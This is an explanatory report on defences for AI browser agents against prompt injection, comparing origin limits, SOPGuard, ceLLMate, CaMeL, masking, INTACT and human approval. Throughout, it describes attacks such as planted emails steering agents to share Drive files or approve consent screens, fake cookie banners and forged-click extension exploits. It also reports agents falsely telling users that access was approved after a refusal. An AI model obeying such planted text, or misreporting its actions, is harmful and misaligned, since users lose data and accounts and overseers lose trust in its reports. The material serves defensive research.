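OpenAI offered logged-out browsing in Atlas, and Anthropic suggests using a separate browser profile for its extension. Microsoft suggests running agents in a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own disk. The table shows what users give up with such measures and which attacks remain possible.

| Measure | Tasks the agent can no longer do | What an attacker can still do |
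|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | Read mail, check an order, change a booking | Mislead the user, or leak what the user typed into the chat |
| Separate profile with few logins | Anything that needs an account outside the profile | Misuse the accounts in the profile |
| Virtual machine | Use files and programs on the user's own computer | Misuse any account the user logs in to inside it |
| Narrow, short-lived credential | Actions outside its permissions, and tasks that outlast it | Steal whatever it can read |
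| Block on local files | Attach a CV or upload a photo from the disk | Misuse websites |
| Block on local services | Test a site under development, run a local notebook | Misuse websites and local files |

A separate profile can keep accounts apart only if they have separate logins. One Google login opens both Gmail and Drive, so a user who wants an agent to read mail without reaching files needs a connector limited to Gmail or a second Google account. Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use the access, but they don't reverse what the agent has already done, such as sharing a folder. Blocks on local files and services work only if they cover every route to them, which Comet's first file block did not.

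These measures suit tasks whose needs are easy to predict, but not a request to find a flight, check it against the calendar and reply to the person who proposed the trip, because the agent needs several accounts at once. For such tasks, developers have to leave the logins in place and restrict what the agent does with them.

### Chrome's permitted origins

In December 2025, Google described a design of this kind, based on *origins*, for Chrome's agent. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so mail.google.com and drive.google.com are different origins, although Google runs both.

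Chrome limits the agent to a set of origins related to the user's task. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two levels of access, read-only and read-and-act. If a user asks the agent to buy the headphones that a review site recommends, the agent needs to read the review site and act on the shop's site, but it does not need to open the user's webmail. A comment planted under the review could still mislead the agent about which headphones to buy, but it could not send the agent to the mailbox.

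*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chrome also keeps the agent from seeing frames that come from unrelated origins. This should protect against hostile adverts like the one the University of Washington researchers used against Atlas.

A second model checks each action but has no access to web content, so an attacker cannot write instructions to it on a page. It is still a soft boundary because it has to judge whether an action suits the task. For example, when Comet left the calendar for another website to accept a meeting, a checker might have found that step plausible.

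None of the papers that describe Chrome's design tested it, and the outside evidence is mixed. In the University of Washington's tests in early 2026, Gemini in Chrome read frames from another site. Chrome may have treated the frame as related to the task because the researchers had asked about facts in it, or Google may not yet have applied the rule to that version. Zenity later steered the same agent to a Jupyter notebook on the user's computer, which few tasks would require. Google has reportedly patched that flaw.

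The design itself has two limits. Iqbal points out that hiding frames has no effect on text that third-party scripts write directly into the main page. Meng and colleagues consider the two levels of access too coarse. For example, an agent allowed to fill a basket on a shop's site is also allowed to place an order.

### A same-origin policy for agents

Chrome limits the agent to defined sets of sites. A proposal from June 2026 also tracks where each piece of text came from. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPGuard, a system that applies the same-origin policy, which browsers already enforce on scripts, to the agent.

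When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin as a label. Anything the model derives from that text, such as a summary or an average, inherits the labels of everything that contributed to it. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and asks the user.

Labeling all of the agent's later text with every origin it has visited would be simpler, but it would cause constant false alarms. If the agent checked a user's bank balance in the morning, the user would get a warning every time it posted a comment that afternoon.

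To measure the problem, the researchers created pages in ten private categories, such as banking, email and insurance, and in five categories where a leak would matter, such as Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages were synthetic. The agent first did a task on a private page, which left private data in its history. It then did another ordinary task on a page where an attacker had planted a request for that data.

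The published results for Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. For Comet, the totals are 92 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The University of Washington researchers had found no injection that worked on Comet, so this study adds new evidence, although the data came from the agent's history instead of a frame. Results varied widely by site. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, the simpler attacks on GPT-5.4 leaked data from a recruitment portal to Reddit in 3 per cent of runs, but from most private pages to Google Forms in every run.

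Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box on that page, the agent copied the frame's data into the box every time. The agent leaked nothing when it visited two ordinary pages one after the other.

Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS reduced the leak rate in the main tests to zero, counting only data written without approval. Scores on four sets of tasks changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points, and tasks took 2.07 to 5.79 per cent longer. If the user approves the transfer when warned, the data goes through. SOPGuard cannot distinguish theft from copying the user intended, such as copying an address from a shop into a message.

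The comparison of origins is a hard boundary, but the labels partly depend on a model identifying which earlier text contributed to a new sentence. The stronger models did this well, averaging at least 0.955 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with human annotators. Attacks designed to corrupt the labels succeeded slightly more often than ordinary attacks.

SOPGuard also checks only certain actions. Wang and colleagues describe checks on tools that type or fill in text, but not on the web addresses an agent opens. ShadowLeak and Zenity's attack on Comet both sent data out through those addresses. The rule would not have stopped the Drive wiper either, because deleting files moves no text between sites.

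Wang and colleagues tested five detectors that scan pages for injected text, and all five performed poorly. One of them, BrowseSafe, missed 41 to 64 per cent of the contaminated pages, depending on the site. Another, WebSentinel, missed almost none but flagged 6 to 44 per cent of clean pages.

### ceLLMate and the request to the server

SOPGuard checks text as the agent types it, while ceLLMate checks what the browser is about to send to a website. Meng and colleagues, from the University of California, San Diego, and the company AI Sequrity, chose this point because the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. Blocking particular steps doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

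An agent's action is much easier to identify from the request that reaches the server. Adding a login key on GitLab, for instance, sends a request to one specific address, however the agent got to the button. ceLLMate relies on websites to publish an *agent sitemap*, which lists these requests and what each one does. Site developers or other trusted parties then write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as allowing an Amazon order only if it is $50 or less. A limit on the number of orders stops an agent from getting around the rule with two orders of $49.

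ceLLMate sets an agent's permissions at the start of each task. A model reads the user's instructions and the available policies, but no web pages, and selects the fewest permissions the task needs. The user confirms them, and they stay fixed while the agent works. ceLLMate then blocks any request that the policies don't allow, even if an attacker controls every click.

This guarantee depends on accurate sitemaps. It also assumes that the agent works only inside web pages, with no access to local files or developer tools, and that no other extension interferes with requests. ceLLMate doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSockets, the type of connection used in AutoJack.

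To test ceLLMate, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. The scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and add the attacker as a collaborator. The user's task needed only permission to read and write issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. But every attack used a forbidden action. ceLLMate cannot stop an attacker from misusing a permitted action, such as posting a phishing link in a comment when the user has asked the agent to comment.

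Pages took 7.25 to 15 per cent longer to load with ceLLMate running. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent completed under it, but they tested how well models chose permissions for 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software development. Three leading models chose the correct set at least 94 per cent of the time in each category. Some errors left out a permission the task needed, so the agent would have failed, and others granted too much. ceLLMate also refuses vague requests. It accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but not the same request without the shop's name.

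The larger obstacle is adoption. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap themselves, with 51 entries, and every other site would need its own.

### Planning before reading

ceLLMate lets an attacker redirect the agent and then blocks the harmful request. Another approach stops the attacker from choosing the agent's steps at all. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL, a design for agents that call well-defined software tools, to agents that operate a screen.

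CaMeL uses two models. The first, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before either model looks at the screen. The second looks at the screen but can only answer questions in that program, such as where a button is or whether a login page is showing. Ordinary software runs the program and uses the answers to choose between branches the planner has already written.

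The guarantee is *control-flow integrity*, meaning nothing on the screen can add a step to the plan. If the user asked for a font change, no web page can make the agent send an email. This assumes the attacker cannot influence the planner or the user's request.

The planner has to account for everything that might appear on the screen, including error messages, missing buttons and windows that are already open. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of each program handled situations that did not arise. It cannot plan a task whose steps are in the content itself, such as "do what my manager's latest email asks".

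The defence greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. With it, the agent completed 31 of those tasks on the first attempt and 62 when it had five attempts. Foerster and colleagues use the five-attempt result when they report that the agent keeps up to 57 per cent of its performance. Five attempts are less useful outside a test, because a failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a file.

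CaMeL was also reported to improve a small open-source model, but that comparison has a similar problem. The protected agent completed 51 of 339 tasks on the first attempt and 77 in up to three attempts, compared with 60 for the unprotected agent. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

### The fake cookie banner

Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own design. Many websites open with a cookie banner, so the planner routinely includes a step to find and click it. The researchers placed a fake cookie banner inside an advert. The second model reported the fake banner's position, the software clicked there, and the browser went to a site the attacker had chosen.

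The guarantee held because the plan did not change. The planner had written "click the cookie banner", and the agent clicked the element that the second model had identified as the banner. The researchers call this *branch steering* because the attacker uses false information to make the agent follow a branch that already exists in the plan. Like agent data injection, it works while the agent is still doing the user's task.

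The cookie step was an easy target because it appears in many plans and doesn't depend on the user's task. To misuse a bank transfer, an attacker would need a plan that already included a transfer, and would probably have to falsify several answers in a row.

Two extra checks had limited success. One compared the second model's answer with the page's code and stopped the attack on one type of advert but not on another. The other used an independent model to confirm the answer, but that model had difficulty distinguishing fake banners from real ones without blocking legitimate clicks. An attack that altered an advert's pixels also got past the checks.

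The original CaMeL could add rules about data, such as one that stops an address from an untrusted document from becoming the recipient of an email. Foerster and colleagues left such rules out because the screen position of a click doesn't identify what the data is for. ceLLMate gets that information from the request to the server, and Foerster and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of defence could work together.

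### Masking untrusted content

CaMeL fails many tasks because its planner cannot see the screen. Nikolić and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, show the agent only the trusted parts of each page. On a shopping site, the agent sees the menus, prices and product descriptions, with a labelled blank in place of each customer review.

If the agent needs information from a review, it queries a separate model, which can return only a true-or-false answer, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The agent can get a review's sentiment or star rating this way, but an attacker cannot fit an instruction into such an answer. As with CaMeL, the guarantee covers the agent's steps but not the accuracy of the answers. A planted review could make the separate model return "positive" for a negative review. If the agent is choosing between several software projects, a false answer could lead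 it to act on the wrong one.

Masking works only if the site owner is honest and the labels are correct. It does not protect users on a fake shop, where the attacker also writes the supposedly trusted parts. Iqbal cites a test in which Comet, in some runs, bought a watch from a fake Walmart store using saved card details without asking for confirmation.

With correct labels, none of the attacks succeeded, even though the researchers had taken them from an existing benchmark and strengthened them. According to Iqbal, a single mislabelled element raised the attacks' success rate from 0 to 6 per cent, close to the 8 per cent for a defence that relied on warnings in the prompt.

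Site owners are best placed to write the labels, and 15 to 30 rules were enough for each of the three real sites the team labelled by hand. Where owners don't write them, the team had a model infer the labels from a page's structure with all the text removed. The model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, 5.8 per cent on Booking.com and 8.5 per cent on GitLab.

Masking reduced task completion far less than CaMeL did. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built sites, agents did about as well with masking as without it, though the typical task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. About 15 per cent of tasks cost less, probably because the agent had less text to read. On a working copy of GitLab, the agent still completed most tasks but could not answer questions such as which feature a user had requested, because the answer is free text. When the user could approve such text before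 the agent received it, the agent did as well as an unprotected one.

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) also hides some content from the agent and restricts what the agent can do with the rest. Its labels can only reduce an element's permissions, which limits the damage from a labelling mistake. The paper claims a substantial reduction in successful attacks, but not a guarantee against them.

### One element at a time

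Even with masking, the agent's model reads the rest of the page in one piece, so hostile text that the labels miss can influence every action the agent takes there. In October 2026, Iqbal proposed INTACT, which splits up this reading.

INTACT uses *web semantics*, the browser's rules about what each part of a page can do. For example, a link can open another page and a form can send data, but a plain heading can do neither. INTACT records what each element can do and which company's script created or changed it. It then selects a relevant part of the page and passes the elements in that part to the model one by one.

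For each page element, the model decides whether the task needs it and whether to click, type or select. It receives the user's request, that element and a log of earlier actions, but no text from other elements. For example, if the log shows that the agent just typed something in the same form, the model can infer that the next button probably starts the search. Program code applies each decision only to the element it was made for, rejects actions the element doesn't support, and asks the user before acting on anything from an outside company.

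If a planted note tells the agent to press "Buy", the model sees the note only when deciding what to do with it. The note contains nothing to press, so the model cannot carry out the instruction at that point, even if it tries to obey. This guarantee assumes that the site itself is honest, and it covers one page at a time.

Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to follow injected instructions, so that the model's own resistance would not affect the result. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent led to a proposed action, which could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Most of these actions involved the attacker's own form fields or buttons. In 546 attempts to make INTACT type private text from the page into such a field, it never copied the text.

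INTACT appears to complete only slightly fewer tasks than a conventional planner, but the evidence is indirect because a model judged the plans and nobody carried them out. On 3.7 per cent of tasks, the model found the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable, but it could not judge about a third of each planner's plans. INTACT cannot compare values in different elements, so it would struggle to find the cheapest of several flights. It is also slow, taking a median of 83 seconds per plan, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the decisions of INTACT's model in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

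INTACT would request consent in 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, and in 58 of those the outside element was a cookie or privacy dialog. The fake cookie banner would therefore also trigger a consent request, but the request would look much like those for genuine banners.

The tests also omit the kind of text used in several of the demonstrated attacks. A Reddit comment or an email reaches the page through the site's own scripts, so INTACT treats it as the site's content and doesn't ask for consent. The text cannot control other buttons, but if it contains a link that seems useful for the task, the agent may click it. Zenity's attack on Atlas began this way, with a comment that linked to a fake newsletter page. INTACT assumes that the site is honest, but the attacker owns the site the agent has now opened.

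### The Drive email in each design

Suppose an agent has access to a user's Gmail and Google Drive, and a stranger sends the user an email telling the agent to share the whole Drive with the stranger. The result depends on what the user asked the agent to do. The table compares a request to summarise today's email with a request to share the budget file with a colleague, Dana, at the address in her latest email. None of the papers tested this case, so the outcomes are inferences from each design's rules.

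| Design | "Summarise today's email" | "Share the budget file with Dana" |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's permitted origins | Drive is outside the set, so the agent cannot open it | Drive is in the set, so only the second model can stop the wrong share |
| SOPGuard | Warns when the agent types the stranger's address into Drive | Gives the same warning for Dana's address and the stranger's |
| ceLLMate | Blocks the sharing request | Allows sharing, possibly with the stranger |
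| CaMeL | The plan has no sharing step | The plan may share the budget file with the wrong address |
| Masking | The agent never receives the instruction, but the user has to approve the text for a summary | The user has to approve the address |
| INTACT | The email cannot control a sharing button | The address cannot pass from Gmail to Drive, so the task fails |

The attack is much easier to stop when the user wants only a summary, because that task doesn't require sharing a file. When the task requires the agent to open Drive and share something, a rule against sharing would block the user as well as the attacker. CaMeL's plan covers only the budget file, so the attacker might receive that file but not the whole Drive. To limit the damage in the same way, ceLLMate would need a policy that distinguishes sharing one file from sharing all of them.

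The user can make the second task safer by typing Dana's address in the request. SOPGuard would then accept her address without a warning, because the address didn't come from a web page, but would still stop the stranger's. CaMeL's planner could write her address into the program, and ceLLMate could enforce it if Google published a policy that limits sharing to a named recipient. With masking, the agent would no longer need to read the address in the email. INTACT could type the address into Drive's sharing form, although the user might have to open that page first.

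## Human approval of the agent's actions

Some isolation designs, such as SOPGuard and INTACT, leave the final decision to the user, and commercial browser agents also prompt the user for approval. An approval protects the user only if a person gave it and understood what the action would do. Researchers showed in 2026 that attackers can prevent either condition from being met.

### What the user sees

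Browser agents use five main forms of approval, and each leaves something out of the user's view.

| Form | What the user sees | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A list of sites and a short description of the steps | The text the agent will read, and the recipients it will choose later |
| Allowing a site | The site's name | Everything the agent will do there |
| Confirming one action | A description of the next step | Where the idea for the step came from |
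| Watching the agent on a sensitive site | The page and the agent's clicks | Hidden text, background tabs and requests that scripts send |
| Taking over for a login or payment | The login or payment page | What the agent changed earlier, and what it will do with the login afterwards |

Allowing a site is the broadest of these approvals. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that a user can "always allow" actions on a site, which lets Claude act there repeatedly without asking. Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. Sending an email is not on that list, so if a user always allows a webmail site, Claude may email a stranger without asking.

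Approving a single action gives the user closer control, but only if the request is specific. When Choi and colleagues made Claude in Chrome mistake a product review for a button, Claude requested approval before clicking but did not identify the button.

A user watching the agent must notice a problem and react in time. Atlas's red ribbon on WhatsApp Web gave some warning, but nothing on the screen explained why the agent was messaging every contact. A script such as the one Zenity ran in Gmail sends its requests without a visible click, and a headless browser has no window to watch.

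In a takeover, the agent stops and the user types the password or presses the payment button. Atlas needed a takeover when it reached Gmail's login page in logged-out mode. Anthropic bars Claude from making purchases in any mode, so the user must do that step. The user sees the final page but may not know how the agent got there. If the agent had changed the delivery address a few pages earlier, as Atlas did at Amazon, the user would have to spot the change at checkout. A password can also reach the model if the software keeps capturing the page during the takeover, because some agents can read password fields.

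### A plan that included Google Drive

In December 2025, Anthropic opened its extension to all paying users with a cautious mode called "ask before acting". Claude wrote a plan at the start of each interaction and displayed it in the side panel for approval. Zenity found that the plan consisted of short phrases describing the steps, such as filling in a form, and a list of expected sites. If a later action fell outside the plan, Claude was supposed to present a new one.

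Zenity's file-sharing attack used this process. Text in the hostile email led Claude to add Google Drive to the list of sites, and the victim approved what looked like a plan to read email and help with Drive. Claude then opened Drive, where the attacker's script shared every file.

The victim had approved the use of Drive, but not the sharing. "Help with Drive" could mean finding a document or renaming a folder, but it could also mean giving a stranger permission to edit everything in the account. The plan did not name a recipient, so the victim had no reason to think of this. The attacker also influenced the wording, since Claude proposed using Drive after reading the email. CaMeL and ceLLMate avoid this problem by fixing the plan or the permissions before any model reads a web page.

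Claude sometimes went beyond the plan even when the plan was accurate. In a test without an attacker, Zenity asked Claude to summarize a page and approved the plan, but Claude then visited Wikipedia, which the plan did not mention. The tool used in Zenity's mail theft did not need approval through the plan.

Anthropic now writes in its guide that Claude uses only the sites in the plan and asks before departing from it. It does not say whether code enforces this. It has also renamed the mode "manually approve" and is replacing the side panel that displays plans. In the newer panel, Anthropic's Cowork agent asks about individual actions instead. The user can allow an action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. However, the newer panel starts in automatic mode, in which Claude reviews its own actions and mostly proceeds without asking the user.

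In every mode, Claude must get explicit permission before it changes permission settings or grants authorisations, and it must never carry out instructions from emails or web content. The rule about instructions is a soft boundary, and the rule about permission settings also depends on Claude recognising when an action falls under it. In Zenity's attack, the sharing happened inside a script whose harmful part Claude had not read.

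### An agent that approved access

A *consent screen* is the page where a service asks whether another company's app may use the account. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether text on an ordinary web page could lead an agent to approve such a request.

In the main scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. An attacker has added a two-sentence note to the page, claiming that an access review is holding up the work and linking to it. The review is a consent screen on another site, where an outside app requests access to the user's billing workspace. The agent follows the link, approves the request, and reports the approval to the user as progress on the task.

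The other scenario involves a *webhook*, a web address to which a service automatically sends notices of account events. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the attacker's note in the guide gives an address to register. The user asked for the setup work but did not choose who would receive the billing data.

Hossen ran both scenarios on a local test server in June 2026. The agents used the Browser Use framework, a headless browser, and either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5.

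| Condition | Runs | Runs in which the unauthorised action went through |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's note, no defence | 73 | 73 |
| Harmless note | 92 | 0 |
| Attacker's note, policy added to the prompt | 10 | 7 |
| Attacker's note, check on the server | 70 | 0 |

The runs with harmless notes show that the agents did not approve things unprompted. This comparison is weaker for the consent screen than the totals suggest, because Hossen removed the link to the screen along with the attacker's note. In the 20 harmless webhook runs, however, the link to the settings page remained, and the agents still registered nothing.

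Under the policy, Haiku was supposed to treat page text as untrusted, accept only the user's task as authorisation for access, and refuse unrelated approvals. The attacker still succeeded in seven of ten runs. With the same policy, the attacker succeeded in only one of ten runs on a different version of the pages, which used standard consent wording and marked the note as untrusted in the page's code. The samples are small, with 95 per cent intervals of 35 to 93 per cent and 0.3 to 45 per cent respectively. But a developer who tested the policy only on the labelled pages would have thought it much safer than it was.

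The check on the server stopped every attack. Before the agent starts, the service receives a record of the app and account, or the webhook address, that the user's task authorises. It accepts only requests that match this record. If the user asks for a summary, the task authorises nothing and the record is empty. The agents followed the attacker's note as readily as before and sent the request in all 70 runs, but the service refused it every time. In 73 further runs with the check in place, the user's task named the action, and the service accepted the request every time.

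The page's request has to match the account the user authorised, as well as the app. In another test, the user authorised access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Haiku tried to approve the page's request in all five runs. GPT-5.5 detected the difference and approved nothing in eight runs.

Hossen used one note in each scenario, worded directly and placed in plain view, so the 73 successes in 73 runs are not a general success rate. On the labelled pages, a less direct note in small print got Haiku to approve access in four of ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Some real services would require a password or second factor at the point of approval, but the test server did not. The models also ran without the probes and classifiers that Anthropic adds to its own extension.

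The server check would be harder to build for real services. A service would have to know that an agent is controlling the session and receive the record of authorised actions through a channel that web pages cannot write to. Hossen's software recognised only two fixed ways of wording an authorised task. Software that interpreted ordinary requests would sometimes block actions the user wanted or allow unwanted ones.

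### Why a consent screen no longer proves consent

A service that shows a consent screen receives only a form with the user's session cookie attached, and treats this as evidence that the account holder read the screen and pressed the button. However, an agent in a logged-in browser can submit the same form with the same cookie.

Attackers tried to exploit consent screens before browser agents existed. In *consent phishing*, they lure a person into approving a malicious app on the genuine screen. In *clickjacking*, they put the genuine screen in a disguised frame, so the person presses the approval button without realising it. Services can prevent clickjacking by refusing to let other sites frame the screen. This doesn't stop an agent from pressing the button, because the agent opens the screen normally. Defences against request forgery don't stop it either.

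Hossen calls the agent a *confused deputy*, a term from a 1988 article by Hardy. Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. When a user named that file as the place to save output, the compiler overwrote it, because nothing checked whether the compiler's permission should apply to a file the user chose. A browser agent acts with the permissions of the user's session, but the page determines what the agent approves.

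Clearer on-screen warnings may not help much. In all 53 consent attacks without a defence, Hossen's screen displayed a permission code containing the word "privileged". In ten of them, the screen also asked the reader to review the request before approving it, but the agents approved it every time.

A steered agent can also pass the attacker's request on to the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the server check stopped, the agent advised the user in its final answer to approve the access review. A user who followed this advice would press the button in person, but because of text that the attacker had written. In two other runs, the agent reported that the access had been approved when the service had refused it. Users therefore need to see the refusal in a message from the service, or from software that reads the service's response, rather than rely only on the agent's summary.

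### Forged clicks

Software can also imitate the user's click on the agent's own controls. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Claude's extension accepted such clicks, a flaw Manifold Security had found in May. On claude.ai, the extension watched for clicks on a button that introduced new users to the product. A click opened the side panel with a preset task. Browsers mark each click event to show whether a script created it, but the extension did not check the mark.

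Another extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore fake the click and choose one of nine preset tasks. Three of them made Claude read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google Doc and its comments.

In "ask before acting" mode, the fake click counted only as the user's request. Claude still displayed an approval box, and the user had to click it before Claude read anything. In "act without asking" mode, no box appeared, so the fake click was enough to start and complete the task. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second.

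The attacker could choose a task but not write new instructions, and The Hacker News does not describe a way to get the data out. The forged click could still help if combined with a hostile email. Zenity's email attack had to wait for the user to ask about the inbox, and a forged click could make that request instead.

Manifold also found that the side panel would skip approvals if its internal address contained a certain setting. Only Claude's extension could create such an address, so attackers could not exploit this flaw by itself, but a later bug could have exposed it. Anthropic closed that report because the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. It closed the forged-click report as part of an earlier one. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July, although Manifold thought the fix would take only one line of code.

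Checking the mark would stop this forged click, but a website cannot use the mark to tell a browser agent from its user. Software that clicks through the browser's control interface produces events with the same mark as a mouse click.

In the earlier report, on ClaudeBleed, LayerX forged the approvals. It used another extension to get past Claude's confirmation requests, which worked because Claude did not tie each approval to a particular action. LayerX also changed the labels on a page so that a button for sharing a file appeared to do something harmless. In May 2026, Anthropic put approval requests in the side panel, where a basic extension could not click them. LayerX then found a way to open a side panel that did not require approval.

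*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a similar danger to Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. BragJack, ClaudeBleed and the forged click all require a malicious extension in the victim's browser, so an email or web page is not enough. This requirement is a substantial obstacle, but the extension in LayerX's demonstration needed no special permissions, so the browser would have given users little warning when they installed it.

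A case from November 2026 extends the problem beyond the browser. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop app, which can run commands on the computer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer or another one signed in to the same Claude account. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the extension could also approve the prompts. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman, whose company sells security products, argues that other Claude features have the same design.

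### What a useful confirmation needs

Program code has to trigger the confirmation, whereas Atlas's rule about messages relied on the model to ask. The confirmation also has to appear outside the web page, so an attacker cannot easily imitate or alter it. The side panel is one such place, but a separate app or device is better when the agent can control the whole browser.

The confirmation also needs a gesture that neither the agent nor another extension can produce. For a low-risk action, a click in a protected part of the browser may be enough if the software checks where the click came from. For transferring money or adding a login key, a fingerprint or a touch on a security key is much stronger evidence that a person is present, though that person may still misunderstand the request.

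To avoid that, the user needs to see the exact recipient and effect of the action. "Allow Claude to use Drive?" would not have revealed Zenity's attack, but "Give this outside address permission to edit all your files?" probably would have. The software should take these details from the request about to reach the service rather than from the agent's description or a button's label, since an attacker can influence both. LayerX recommends that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once. Otherwise, an approval for a harmless step could also authorize a harmful one.

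If nobody answers an approval request, the software has to refuse the action. This matters most for headless agents and scheduled tasks. The agent can finish the rest of the task and leave the refused action for later. A refusal also has to hold when the agent tries again. In Hossen's 70 runs with the server check, the agents sent 103 requests, because some tried again after the service had refused them. If a user had been answering, those agents would have asked again about something the user had just rejected, and a tired user might eventually have agreed.

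A confirmation step works only if the agent cannot take the action without it. Atlas's purchase block did not meet this condition because the agent could still order through Rufus. Confirmation is also impractical against some kinds of theft, because no user could check every address an agent opens. Preventing those thefts requires automatic limits on data flow.

### The cost in interruptions

People who see too many approval requests may stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Zenity warns that "ask before acting" can quickly cause it and tempt users to switch to the mode without approvals. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension "Claude" Poses Security Risks as Hackers Could Abuse AI* (2026) repeats the warning. The warning is plausible, but neither source includes data on how people respond to a browser agent. Hossen cites research from before browser agents existed, but it concerns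 people who were tricked into granting browser permissions, so it does not measure fatigue.

Approving every action could be a large burden on the user. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day and asks about each one, and the user spends four seconds on each request. The user then answers 14,600 requests a year, which takes about 16 hours. If one of those requests comes from an attack, the user has to recognise it among 14,599 ordinary ones. If the agent asks only before it sends, shares, pays, deletes or grants access, and this happens twice a day, the user answers 730 requests a year in about 49 minutes. The harmful request is still rare, but the user has much more reason to read each one.

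The figures are invented, and the saving depends on the software requesting approval at the right moments. Users who get frequent requests about cookie banners, like many of INTACT's, learn that the safe answer is almost always yes.

Anthropic's automatic mode reduces interruptions by leaving most decisions to its classifier. After a block, Claude looks for another way to finish the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking about each step. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a check before consequential actions, such as submitting a form. Approving access on a consent screen is also a form submission, so the check should at least apply to attacks like Hossen's. Anthropic still advises people to consider manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

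The user can also avoid some interruptions by giving more detail at the start. Under Hossen's server check, a request to register a named webhook address went through without another question. A request to complete whatever setup tasks a guide listed authorised no address, so the user had to restate the task with the address in it. This takes some effort, and a person who copies the address from the attacker's page without checking it gets no protection. But the user makes one decision about their own task instead of judging a long series of steps that the agent proposes.
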